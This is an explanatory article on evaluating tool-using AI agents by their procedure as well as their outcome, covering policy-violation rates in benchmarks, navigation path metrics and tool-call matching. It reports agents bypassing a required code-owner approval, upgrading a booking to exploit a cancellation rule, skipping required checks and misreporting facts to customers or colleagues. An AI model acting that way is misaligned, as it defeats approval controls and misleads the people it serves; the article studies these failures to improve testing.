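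The machine also stores history compactly. Its reward is Markov in the pair of environment state and machine state, though not in the environment state alone, so here the evaluator has to store only whether the check has happened. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines and temporal logic can both express an ordering with the same either-or pattern as the counterexample above. Temporal logic can't express some orderings that a Markov reward can, so it isn't strictly more expressive.

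An agent that checked order 1041 and then refunded order 1042 would satisfy both versions of the refund rule unless the events include the order number. The formula also holds for a run with no refund, so a tester also has to check the outcome. A finite-state machine can't count without limit, so it can enforce "at most two refunds per customer" but not "never more refunds than returned parcels" if the numbers have no upper bound.

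*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the steps together break the rules. At the shop, an agent with a refund limit of $100 per customer might give one customer three $40 refunds. Each refund is within the limit, but they total $120.

Most procedures are written in ordinary prose, and turning them into formulas by hand is slow. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from written task descriptions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's prompts and checks whole transcripts against them.

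### How often a pass hides a broken rule

Estimates vary widely because researchers count different things. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the broadest definition. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench and had GPT-5 judge the transcripts. As in ThinkingBox, a single fault cancelled a pass. A passing run also had to meet six conditions: the agent obeyed the rules, described them correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

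| Model | Tasks | Original success rate | After the six conditions | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

The conditions reverse the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on the retail tasks. In one airline run, Kimi changed a reservation exactly as the task required, so the database was correct. But it told the customer that an 11 pm flight would leave at 5 pm, which would have meant a six-hour wait at the airport.

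That agent misinformed the customer, which is a different fault from skipping a required check. The headline range of 27 to 78 per cent includes both. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline passes by hand and confirmed 124. In 50 of the 131, the agent had done, offered or decided something that the rules didn't allow. Those cases make up about 11 per cent of airline passes for GPT-5, 15 per cent for Kimi and 28 per cent for Mistral. These figures could be too low, because the reviewers didn't look for faults that the judge had missed.

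Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, count something narrower: runs in which the agent changed the database correctly without having looked up the facts that made the change permissible. For example, a customer says they booked this morning and asks to cancel under a 24-hour rule. The agent cancels without checking the booking date, and the customer happens to be telling the truth. The method works through each call that changes the database:

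1. Run a short program, generated from the written rules, that decides whether the call is allowed.
2. Note which facts the program has to look up.
3. Search the earlier part of the transcript for any call that returned those facts.
4. If there is none, record a near-miss.

Under this definition, the refund agent might have done nothing wrong by skipping step 4. Its order lookup had already shown that the order was delivered 12 days earlier, which is all it needed to apply the 30-day rule. The run still violates the temporal formula, which requires the eligibility check itself. A tester has to decide whether the procedure requires a particular action or only the knowledge that the action provides.

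Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks, with 200 runs each. Near-misses occurred in 8 to 17 per cent of the runs that contained a state-changing call, or 4 to 8.5 per cent of all runs. In the most common near-miss, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without checking that flight's status. The measured rate depends heavily on the quality of the search in step 3. One author labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7 per cent. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave a rate of 17 to 20 per cent.

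*PolicyGuide* (2026) counted calls instead of runs and found larger figures. In passing runs, a plain agent had skipped a required lookup before 25.4 per cent of state-changing calls on airline tasks and 47.6 per cent on retail tasks. The paper also used different rules, so these figures don't contradict the lower ones.

Agents often don't need to break a rule to finish the task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden calls as the agent makes them. It blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 76 per cent of those runs. In retail, it blocked at least one call in 131 of 1,368 runs, and the agent completed the task in 82 per cent of them.

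*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many violations an outcome check would miss. Its program collects rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and general knowledge of the business, then splits them into 551 test conditions of the form "given this situation, when the customer asks for this, then the agent must do that". It sets up each situation in τ²-bench, plays the customer and checks the messages, tool calls and changes to the data. In one example, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it and charges Bob's card without checking whose reservation it is.

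Agents built on two models broke 89 and 121 of these conditions, and two reviewers confirmed each violation. In about 60 per cent of the faulty runs, the fault was not visible in the final database. Some of these runs left the database unchanged (42 per cent of all faulty runs for one model and 37 per cent for the other). The rest of these runs left it in a state that a correct run could also have produced, for instance because the agent made a permitted change without asking the customer to confirm.

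This 60 per cent is a share of faulty runs, so it doesn't measure how common faults are. Quan and colleagues designed their simulated customers to be difficult. For the model they studied in most detail, only 1.2 per cent of runs with a straightforward customer contained a fault. About half of the rules one model broke, and over a third of those the other broke, appeared nowhere in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions. An airline would still object if its agent charged Bob for Alice's bag, but breaking an unstated rule isn't disobedience, and the remedy may be a better tool or clearer instructions.

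### What the agent was allowed to see, and when

Some rules concern the information an agent bases its answer on. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked whether an employee, Morgan, could have known by March 5 that a client was likely to leave. A report from March 12 names the client as a risk. An agent that answers "yes" because of that report may be right, but Morgan couldn't have read it by March 5. Flynt calls this "state-invalid correctness", meaning that the answer is true but the agent had no valid way to reach it.

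GroundEval compares a record of the agent's searches and downloads with a contract that a person has reviewed. The contract specifies which documents each employee may open, when each document was created, and where the agent must look before concluding that something didn't happen. It doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps. A program then scores the answer and the path separately and combines the two scores using weights that depend on the type of question.

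| Type of question | Example | Weight of answer | Weight of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Could Morgan have known by March 5? | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual | Would an earlier fix have brought the report forward? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Silence | Did anyone write a report on this incident? | 0.30 | 0.70 |

An agent that correctly answers "no" to the last question without searching gets 1 for the answer and 0 for the path, so its combined score is 0.30. GroundEval can lower the score further if the agent opened documents that were off limits or too recent. In one case, an agent scored 0 because it never retrieved the document its answer depended on, although two language-model judges had given the answer at least 0.85.

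The same record and contract always produce the same score, but someone has to supply accurate permissions and dates. The record also shows only what the agent opened, not what it relied on, so an agent that opened the right document and then guessed would get full marks for its path.

### Detours, repairs, refusals and luck

A path check can be too strict as well as too lenient. If the refund agent looks up order 1042 twice, or mistypes the order number and corrects it after an error message, it has wasted a little time but broken no rule. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how common invalid calls are by recording the first call in each run that the environment couldn't carry out. In one setting, an agent built on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 94 per cent of runs, but only 47 per cent of its runs were free of invalid calls. At least half of its successful runs therefore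 included an invalid call. Failing all of those runs would penalize the agent even though it recovered. Some detours do break rules, however. Unnecessarily opening another customer's order leaves the database unchanged but may violate that customer's privacy.

Side effects are harder to judge when the agent later undoes them. Suppose it refunds the wrong order, notices, and reverses the payment. A comparison of the final balances finds nothing wrong, though the other customer may already have received two confusing emails. Whether the run should pass depends on which rule the shop meant:

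- G (¬wrong_refund): the agent never refunds the wrong order.
- G (wrong_refund → F reversed): if the agent refunds the wrong order, it reverses the refund at some later step (F means "now or later").

The run breaks the first rule but follows the second. The first rule is reasonable for actions the agent may be unable to take back, such as a bank transfer or a message to a customer. The second is reasonable for an internal draft that nobody has read.

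Refusals need a path check too, because an agent that does nothing can be mistaken for one that correctly refused. Even an agent that looks up the facts before declining can make a mistake. In a case from Cao and colleagues, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the account and saw that the membership was regular, but then handed the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The agent passed the test because it had changed nothing, but the colleague might well have paid the compensation because of the note.

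In another of their cases, the agent correctly refused to cancel a ticket, change it or add insurance, then offered the customer a new booking, which the rules allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in that same message, before the agent could make the booking. The run passed only because of this accident. If the agent had made the booking, the database would have differed from the target and the evaluator would have failed the run, even though the agent had done everything right.

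Sometimes an agent must leave its task unfinished to follow the rules. This is always the case in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), so a success rate based on the goal alone would reward violations. In one run, an agent needed a code owner's approval to merge a change, so it used an emergency option to appoint a reviewer who had already approved the change as an interim code owner.

That agent defeated the purpose of the approval while staying within the system's permissions. Other workarounds are more debatable. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline agent that upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. The τ²-bench evaluator gave full credit, while *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a violation. The written rules may not settle whether a workaround is allowed, and a path check can't be more definite than the rules it enforces. According to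 *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the later τ³-bench contains two tasks governed by the same clause, but the expected answer permits a workaround in one and refuses it in the other.

An agent may also break a clear rule for a good reason, for example by refunding a kettle on day 31 because the shop's website was down on day 30. Many managers would approve, but a formula for the 30-day rule would fail the run. If the shop anticipates the exception, it can write it into the rule. Otherwise it is better to report the outcome and the violation separately and let a person weigh them, since a single pass or fail hides the conflict. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats every violation as equally serious and suggest weighting violations by risk.

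Luck is hard to separate from skill because a shortcut may rest on real evidence. Some tasks in *DataTrace* (2026) require an agent to find the cause of a fault in a company's data. When the cause was a renamed column, the error message gave the column's name. GPT-5 identified the cause every time but averaged only 0.37 on one of the benchmark's measures of evidence. An engineer might also start from the error message, so the low score doesn't prove that the agent was guessing. To check, *DataTrace* replaces the message with a generic one and tests whether the agent still finds the cause.

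In a simulated environment, the tester can run the same test on the refund by resetting the shop, changing the delivery date of order 1042 to 45 days ago, and having the customer claim that the kettle arrived 12 days ago. An agent that checks the date will refuse the refund, while one that takes the customer's word will issue it. This time the mistake will be in the database, where an ordinary outcome check can find it.

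## Comparing a path with the shortest path or a reference path

Each rule about a path covers only one requirement. To score a whole path, a tester can compare it with the shortest possible path or with a reference trajectory, which is an example of doing the task correctly that someone has written or recorded in advance. Researchers in robot navigation were the first to standardise such scores. A simulated building comes with a map, so a program can calculate the shortest route through it.

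### Success weighted by path length

By 2018, papers on navigation used so many incompatible tasks and scores that researchers set up a working group to agree on common ones. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presents the group's recommendations. A run succeeds only if the agent declares that it has finished while it is close enough to the goal, by default within twice its body width. An agent gets no credit for passing the goal and carrying on, because it may not have recognised the place. Distance to the goal is measured along the shortest route the agent could travel, so a goal on the other side of a wall may be far away.

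The group's main score, success weighted by path length (SPL), combines this verdict with a measure of efficiency. For run i, let Sᵢ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ the length of the path the agent took. The efficiency of the run is

eᵢ = ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

An agent that travels 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away has an efficiency of 0.5. An agent may stop slightly short of the goal and so travel less than ℓᵢ, but taking the larger of the two lengths keeps its efficiency from rising above 1. SPL is the average of success times efficiency over N runs:

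SPL = (S₁e₁ + S₂e₂ + … + S_N e_N) / N

Failed runs add nothing to the sum. If K of the N runs succeed, SPL is therefore the success rate multiplied by the average efficiency of the successful runs:

SPL = (K / N) × (average e over the K successful runs)

Very different agents can have the same product, as in the examples that Anderson and colleagues give.

| Agent | Success rate | Efficiency when successful | SPL |
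|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect paths, but reaches only half the goals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reaches every goal by a path twice as long as necessary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches half the goals by paths twice as long as necessary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A hospital choosing a robot to carry medicines would probably prefer the second agent to the first, but both have the same SPL. Evaluations should therefore report the success rate alongside SPL. Anderson and colleagues considered SPL a strict measure and expected 0.5 to be a good score in a complex, unfamiliar building. They suggested having people attempt each set of tasks to find out what a good score would be.

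### What SPL misses

*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists several faults of SPL that specialists knew about but other users might not. One is that every failure scores zero. An agent that crosses 30 metres of a building and stops just outside the permitted radius scores the same as one that never moved, so a different measure is needed to credit unfinished runs.

The sharp cutoff also makes SPL noisy. Suppose an agent takes nearly the same path every time, with an efficiency of 0.9, but small motor errors make it stop outside the radius half the time. Each run then scores either 0.9 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45. Even the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.045, so two testers could easily report 0.41 and 0.49 for the same agent.

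SPL also depends on the length of the task. A two-metre detour on a two-metre route gives an efficiency of 0.5, while the same detour on a 20-metre route gives 0.91. Batra and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores between datasets with very different shortest-path lengths.

Finally, SPL counts only distance, so an agent loses no points for turning a full circle at every corner to look around. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, showed how this can favour the slower of two robots. Both robots had the same maximum speeds, but one had to stop whenever it turned, while the other could drive in curves. The results below are from a real apartment, with three trials of each of two routes.

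| Robot | Distance | Time | SPL (× 100) | SCT (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops to turn | 6.8 m | 74 s | 91 | 37 |
| Drives in curves | 7.0 m | 48 s | 89 | 57 |

SCT (success weighted by completion time) has the same form as SPL but replaces the two path lengths with the agent's completion time and the fastest time possible given how it moves. In the apartment test, the two-point gap in SPL is smaller than the variation between trials, so that test alone doesn't prove that SPL ranks the slower robot higher. The simulated results are clearer. On routes that every agent completed, the robot that stopped to turn scored higher on SPL (95 to 92) but lower on SCT (72 to 94).

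The fastest time is harder to calculate than the shortest path because it depends on the robot as well as the building. Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a separate search program to calculate it.

SPL has a more serious problem with software agents. Suppose a tester applies it to the kettle refund, counting tool calls instead of metres. The shortest path to the correct database is one call, the refund itself. An agent that made only that call would have an efficiency of 1, while one that followed all six steps of the original example would get 1/6. The tester needs to compare the run with an acceptable path, which may be longer than the shortest one.

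### Measuring how closely an agent followed a route

Navigation researchers had a similar problem with robots that follow instructions. A robot told to go through the kitchen and along the corridor can reach the right place by cutting across the bedroom, but it has then disobeyed the instruction. These tasks come with a reference path, and researchers need a way to compare the agent's path with it.

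Success weighted by edit distance (SED) was one of two early measures that were only partly successful. It counts how many moves a program would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's path into the reference path. It treats moves as either identical or different, so an agent that travels ten centimetres to the side of the reference path scores as badly as one in another room.

Coverage weighted by length score (CLS) uses distances instead. It measures how near the agent came to each point of the reference path and lowers the score if the total length is wrong, but it ignores order. If the reference path goes from a to b to c and back to a, an agent that visits c before b still gets a perfect score. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to collect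 a newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that went to the bedroom first would arrive there without the newspaper.

Their own measure adapts dynamic time warping (DTW), a method long used in speech processing to compare recordings spoken at different speeds. It works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from every reference point to every point on the agent's path.
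2. Pair the points so that start goes with start and end with end, and the pairing never moves backwards along either path. One point may have several partners.
3. Add up the distances between partners, and choose the pairing with the smallest total. This total is the DTW.
4. Divide it by the number of reference points times a threshold distance, usually the distance that counts as reaching the goal.
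5. Take the negative exponential, which turns a total of 0 into a score of 1 and larger totals into scores closer to 0.

The result is normalised dynamic time warping, or nDTW. For a reference R with |R| points, an agent's path Q and a threshold d,

nDTW = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| × d))

Suppose the reference path is (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), the agent's path is (0,0), (1,1), (2,0), the threshold is 1 and there are no obstacles. Each cell below gives the distance between two points and, in brackets, the smallest total distance for any pairing up to that cell. This total is the cell's own distance plus the smallest total among its neighbours above, to the left and diagonally above left.

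| Reference point | Agent at (0,0) | Agent at (1,1) | Agent at (2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 (0) | 1.41 (1.41) | 2 (3.41) |
| (1,0) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (2) |
| (2,0) | 2 (3) | 1.41 (2.41) | 0 (1) |

The total in the bottom right cell is 1, which comes from pairing the points in order. So nDTW is exp(−1/3), or about 0.72.

Success weighted by nDTW (SDTW) multiplies nDTW by 1 if the agent reached the goal and by 0 if it didn't. Here the agent reached it, so SDTW is also 0.72. If the last point had been (2,2), nDTW would have been exp(−1), or 0.37, and SDTW would have been 0.

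This method also detects the reversed trip. If a, b and c are each one unit apart and the threshold is 1, visiting them in the wrong order gives a DTW of 2 and an nDTW of exp(−2/4), or 0.61.

An agent's nDTW score can depend on how densely the points lie along the paths, although Ilharco and colleagues say it doesn't. The formula divides by the number of reference points but not by the number of points on the agent's path. Adding the midpoints (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5) to the agent's detour raises the DTW from 1 to 2.41 and lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.45, even though the agent moved in the same way. Adding midpoints to both paths gives a score of 0.67. Testers should therefore record both paths at the same spacing.

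To test whether the scores match people's judgments, Ilharco and colleagues drew random paths on a grid and showed them to nine raters in sets of one blue reference path and five orange alternatives. The raters imagined telling a robot to take the blue path, then ranked the orange paths by which they would prefer it to take. There were 505 sets in two separate studies. For each set, the researchers checked which of two measures correlated better with the rater's ranking.

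| Comparison | Sets where the DTW measure did better | Sets where the other did better |
|---|---|---|
| nDTW and distance from the goal at the end | 254 | 9 |
| nDTW and CLS | 162 | 46 |
| SDTW and SPL | 219 | 17 |
| SDTW and SED | 213 | 26 |

Leaving out ties, nDTW beat its closest rival, CLS, in 78 per cent of sets. The raters knew that the robot had been told to take the blue path, so this is good evidence that nDTW measures how well an agent follows a prescribed route. It doesn't show whether following the route matters in a given task.

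nDTW and SDTW are still in use. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, list nine measures, including both of these, SPL and the plain success rate. CLS and SED are not on the list. It does include oracle success, which counts a run if the agent came close enough to the goal at any time. If this is much higher than ordinary success, the agent's main difficulty is knowing when to stop.

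### Matching tool calls

Two tool calls, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund, have no obvious distance between them, unlike two points in a building. Most evaluators of tool-using agents therefore treat two calls as either the same or different, as SED does with moves. These evaluators differ in whether they allow calls to be missing, added or out of order.

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines three kinds of match. An exact match requires the same calls as the reference in the same order. An in-order match requires all the reference calls in order but allows extra ones, and an any-order match allows both extra calls and a different order. LangChain's *Agent Evals* offers four modes. "Strict" requires the same calls in the same order, and "unordered" requires the same calls in any order with no extras. "Subset" allows no calls beyond the reference, and "superset" requires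 at least the reference calls.

The names "subset" and "superset" aren't standard. Future AGI's *Trajectory Match* swaps their meanings, so a test with the same name forbids extra calls in one product and requires every reference call in another.

The reference path for the refund has six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the rules, check eligibility, issue the refund, and reply. These are the results for five runs under each mode.

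| Run | Exact | In order, extras allowed | Any order, extras allowed (superset) | Any order, no extras (unordered) | No extras, gaps allowed (subset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Also looks up the parcel's tracking page | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Skips the eligibility check | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Reads the rules before looking up the order | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
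| Refunds before checking eligibility | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last two rows are identical. Reading the rules early is harmless and refunding before the check breaks the shop's procedure, but no mode distinguishes the two, because a single reference path doesn't record which parts of its order matter.

The result also depends on how the evaluator decides whether two calls match. LangChain's evaluator requires the same tool and the same arguments by default, so a refund of $400 doesn't match one of $40. An evaluator that compared only tool names would treat the two refunds as a match. But requiring identical arguments can fail an agent for harmless differences, such as asking a search tool for 20 results instead of 10.

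*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) combines several of these checks. Its reference trajectories are either parallel, with independent tool calls, or sequential, with later calls that depend on earlier ones. It reports whether the agent's trajectory matches the reference exactly, whether it includes the required tools, and whether the tools' inputs have the right format and values. Where no reference exists, a language model judges the trajectory.

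*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) uses TRAJECT-Bench to study agents' memory. According to the paper, the model in this benchmark mainly has to predict the calls in one go, with descriptions of all the tools in its prompt. A good score in that setting shows that a model can plan a sequence of calls, but it is little evidence of how the model would react to an unexpected result halfway through. The paper therefore turned the tasks into multi-step runs in which an agent has to search for a tool before it can call it.

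### Precision, recall and the cost of a missing step

Testers who want a score between 0 and 1 often use precision and recall, here applied to calls instead of runs. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If M calls match, the agent made n calls and the reference has m, this simplifies to 2M / (n + m).

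| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the eligibility check | 5/5 | 5/6 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| One harmless extra lookup | 6/7 | 6/6 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| Two harmless extra lookups | 6/8 | 6/6 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| Refunds before checking eligibility | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1 |

The run with the breach scores almost the same as the run with one extra lookup and better than the run with two. An agent that refunds first and checks afterwards gets a perfect score because F1 ignores order. In longer tasks, a missing step lowers F1 even less. If the reference has 20 calls, a run that skips one still scores 0.97. Reporting precision and recall separately helps, since only the first run in the table has a recall below 1, but recall doesn't show which step is missing. Skipping the step of reading the rules would lower it by the same amount as skipping the eligibility check.

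Precision and recall can also miss repeated calls. Google Cloud defines precision by counting how many of the agent's actions also appear in the reference. Taken literally, an agent that issues the $40 refund twice but otherwise follows the reference has perfect precision and recall, because both calls match the refund in the reference.

*AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, avoids this by pairing each call with at most one other. It searches for the pairing that matches the most calls, which matters when one call could match several. Suppose the reference has two lookups, one that specifies only order 1042 and one that also requests its delivery history, and the evaluator allows extra arguments. The agent makes both lookups, starting with the detailed one. A program that pairs each call with the first reference lookup it fits may pair the agent's detailed lookup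 with the simple one in the reference, leaving the agent's simple lookup unmatched. Pairing the two detailed lookups and the two simple lookups matches both calls.

### Should testers grade the route at all?

Anthropic's 2026 guidance on evaluating agents advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls. In the company's experience, such tests break too easily because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody planned for. The guidance says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks. It recommends having a language model assess whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

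*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) presents evidence that good runs often leave the reference path. Shahnovsky and Dror completed 794 of WebArena's 812 tasks by hand and recorded every step. They then ran two agents on the tasks and used a language model to find which human steps each agent had matched.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Human steps matched, all tasks | Human steps matched, completed tasks |
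|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses one step at a time | 38.4% | 82% | 89% |
| Writes a full plan first | 36.3% | 58% | 63% |

The two agents completed nearly the same share of tasks, although one followed the human path much more closely. That agent matched most of the human steps but still failed most of the tasks. The planning agent matched fewer than two thirds of the human steps, even on the tasks it completed. On these tasks, then, measuring similarity to one person's path is a poor substitute for checking the result.

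Grading the path is most justified when the procedure is part of the job. LangChain gives the example of an agent that must look up a policy before authorising an action. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) documentation recommends comparing tool calls when validating required workflows and in regression tests, which check that an update hasn't accidentally changed an agent's behaviour. In a regression test, a mismatch can prompt someone to look at the run without counting as a failure.

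Anthropic's own examples include some checks on the path. In its illustrative evaluation of a refund, the agent must verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation. Another check covers the final state of the ticket and refund. An agent that never verified the customer would fail the check on required calls, but one that did so after issuing the refund could pass, because the list of calls doesn't specify an order.

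The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. The practical problem is writing a reference that is strict only about what the task requires.

Combining a path score with an end-state score doesn't solve it. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, points out that independent lookups can come in any order and combines three terms in its reward:

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

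R_traj measures the match with the reference calls, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length penalises unnecessarily long runs. If a tester used F1 for R_traj and set α to 0.5, an agent that skipped the eligibility check would score 0.955 before the length penalty, and one that made a harmless extra lookup would score 0.962. If the longer run's penalty were greater by more than 0.007, the agent that broke the procedure would score higher.

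### Several references and partial orders

The simplest way to allow different routes is to list them. AuditKIT accepts several references for a task and scores each run against the one that fits it best, so an agent doesn't fail for choosing one good route over another. But as *AuditKIT* acknowledges, choosing the reference after seeing the run makes the score optimistic, and a match isn't independent evidence that the agent completed the task.

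Lists also grow quickly. If the four reading steps of the refund may come in any order, a tester needs 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 references to cover them. A partial order is more compact, because it states only which steps must come before which others. For the kettle shop, three requirements are enough:

- verify the customer before the refund
- check eligibility before the refund
- refund before telling the customer that the money is on its way

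An evaluator that requires these four steps in this partial order, with exactly one refund, classifies every run in the table of matching modes correctly. It accepts the runs with the extra lookup and the early reading of the rules, and rejects the runs where the eligibility check is missing or late. It is very close to the temporal rule from the previous section and depends on the same judgment about what the procedure demands. If it requires a sequence the shop never asked for, it will reject acceptable runs.

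*M^3-Bench* (2025), which tests agents that work with images and text, treats the tool calls within a step as unordered. It pairs the agent's calls with reference calls to the same tool, even if they occur at different steps, so an agent still gets credit for a correct call that follows a mistaken one. Pairing calls this way is fair to agents that recover from errors, but it wouldn't by itself penalise an eligibility check that came after the refund.

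*AgentLens* (2026) scores coding agents against a graph of states for each task. The score depends on how many of these states a run visits and whether it visits them in roughly the right order, with deductions for backtracking and blind retries. The score is meant to expose "lucky passes", in which the code passes its tests after a poor process. People may still disagree about whether a retry was blind or a sensible experiment.

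A tester can measure efficiency without a reference path. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) presents TRACE, which collects the evidence an agent got from its tools and looks for any that the final answer didn't need. In tests on sets of correct and efficient runs that differed only in the sequence of tool calls, the sequence didn't affect TRACE's efficiency score. In the refund example, TRACE could mark the tracking lookup as unnecessary without comparing the run to a standard path. But it might also mark a required safety check as unnecessary if the check's result never changed the answer.

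### Matching only the actions that change something

Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE) ignore most of the route and check only write actions, those that change the state of the environment. *ARE* (2025) describes the platform and Gaia2, a benchmark of 800 tasks in a simulated phone with email, calendar, messaging and other apps. For each task, people annotated the smallest set of write actions that solves it and drew arrows between actions that depend on each other. The verifier then works through these steps:

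1. Count the agent's write actions by tool. The counts must be the same as in the reference.
2. Take the reference actions in an order that respects the arrows, and look for an agent action that matches each one.
3. Compare the arguments. Some must be identical, such as the identifier of the email the agent is answering. For others, such as the text of the reply, a language model decides whether they are equivalent.
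4. Check that every action on which this one depends has already found a match earlier in the run.
5. If the task sets a delay, check that the agent acted within the permitted time.

The run passes if every reference action matches an action the agent took. If actions A and B both depend on C, the agent must perform C first but may perform A and B in either order. It may also perform any number of read actions. *Gaia2* (2026) calls this approach "goal-oriented" rather than "path-optimal".

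Checking each write action gives more detail than comparing only the end states. If an agent adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then fixes it, the final calendar may be correct, but the extra action makes the run fail at step 1.

Meta's researchers tested the verifier on 450 runs with human labels. They compared it with a baseline that gave a language model all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B.

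| Evaluator | Agreement with the labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Nearly half of the runs that the language model accepted were bad, compared with about 1 per cent of those the verifier accepted. The verifier rejected about 5 per cent of the good runs. It helped to split the work into small comparisons, most of them done by a program.

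The labels recorded which verdict the verifier was expected to give, so high agreement shows that it applies its criteria correctly, but is weaker evidence that the criteria are right. The verifier accepts only one set of write actions for each task. If the reference sends a message through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the run fails even if the right person receives the right words. Gaia2's tasks were written with little ambiguity to avoid such cases, and a company that applied the method to its own tasks would have to write them the same way.

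A verifier that ignores reads can also miss skipped steps. In the kettle refund, it would match only the payment and the reply, so it would pass an agent that never verified the customer or checked eligibility. To enforce those steps, the shop would have to add them to the reference graph or have its tools record them in the database.

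## Partial credit for progress

An agent that stops just before issuing a correct refund fails an end-state check, and so does one that never starts. A progress score distinguishes the two by measuring how much of the task a run has achieved at a given step. Progress is not the same as similarity to a reference path, because an agent can get halfway through a task by a route that differs from the reference.

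### Subgoals and the progress rate

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a progress rate for language-model agents and applied it to nine kinds of task, including household chores, games and web browsing. For most of them, they divided the goal into K subgoals. The progress rate at step t is the largest share of subgoals that any state up to then has matched:

rₜ = max over i ≤ t of [f(sᵢ, g₁) + … + f(sᵢ, g_K)] / K

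Here f(s, g) is 1 if state s matches subgoal g and 0 if it doesn't. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25, and detours don't lower it. The program has to record which subgoals the agent has already reached, since an egg in the microwave is no longer in the agent's hand. For a spreadsheet task, f can instead measure how closely the cells match the finished table, so the task needs no subgoals.

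Four of the paper's authors rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their average rating and the progress rate was above 0.95 on every task. However, the authors had also written the subgoals, so outside raters might agree less with the progress rate.

The progress rate is most useful when nearly every run fails. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed only 2.1 and 3.9 per cent of tasks, but their average progress was 18.9 and 24.6 per cent. However, people have to label the subgoals by hand. Ma and colleagues also had to edit about 5 per cent of the problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals.

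### Checkpoints with points

Some subgoals matter more than others. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built 175 tasks in a simulated software company and gave each task checkpoints worth different numbers of points. The score for a run is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one task, an agent has to close a two-week block of work on a software project.

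| Checkpoint | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next block | 2 of 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 of 1 |
| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 1 of 2 (download only) |
| Write and share a report | 0 of 2 |
| Revise the report after feedback | 0 of 1 |

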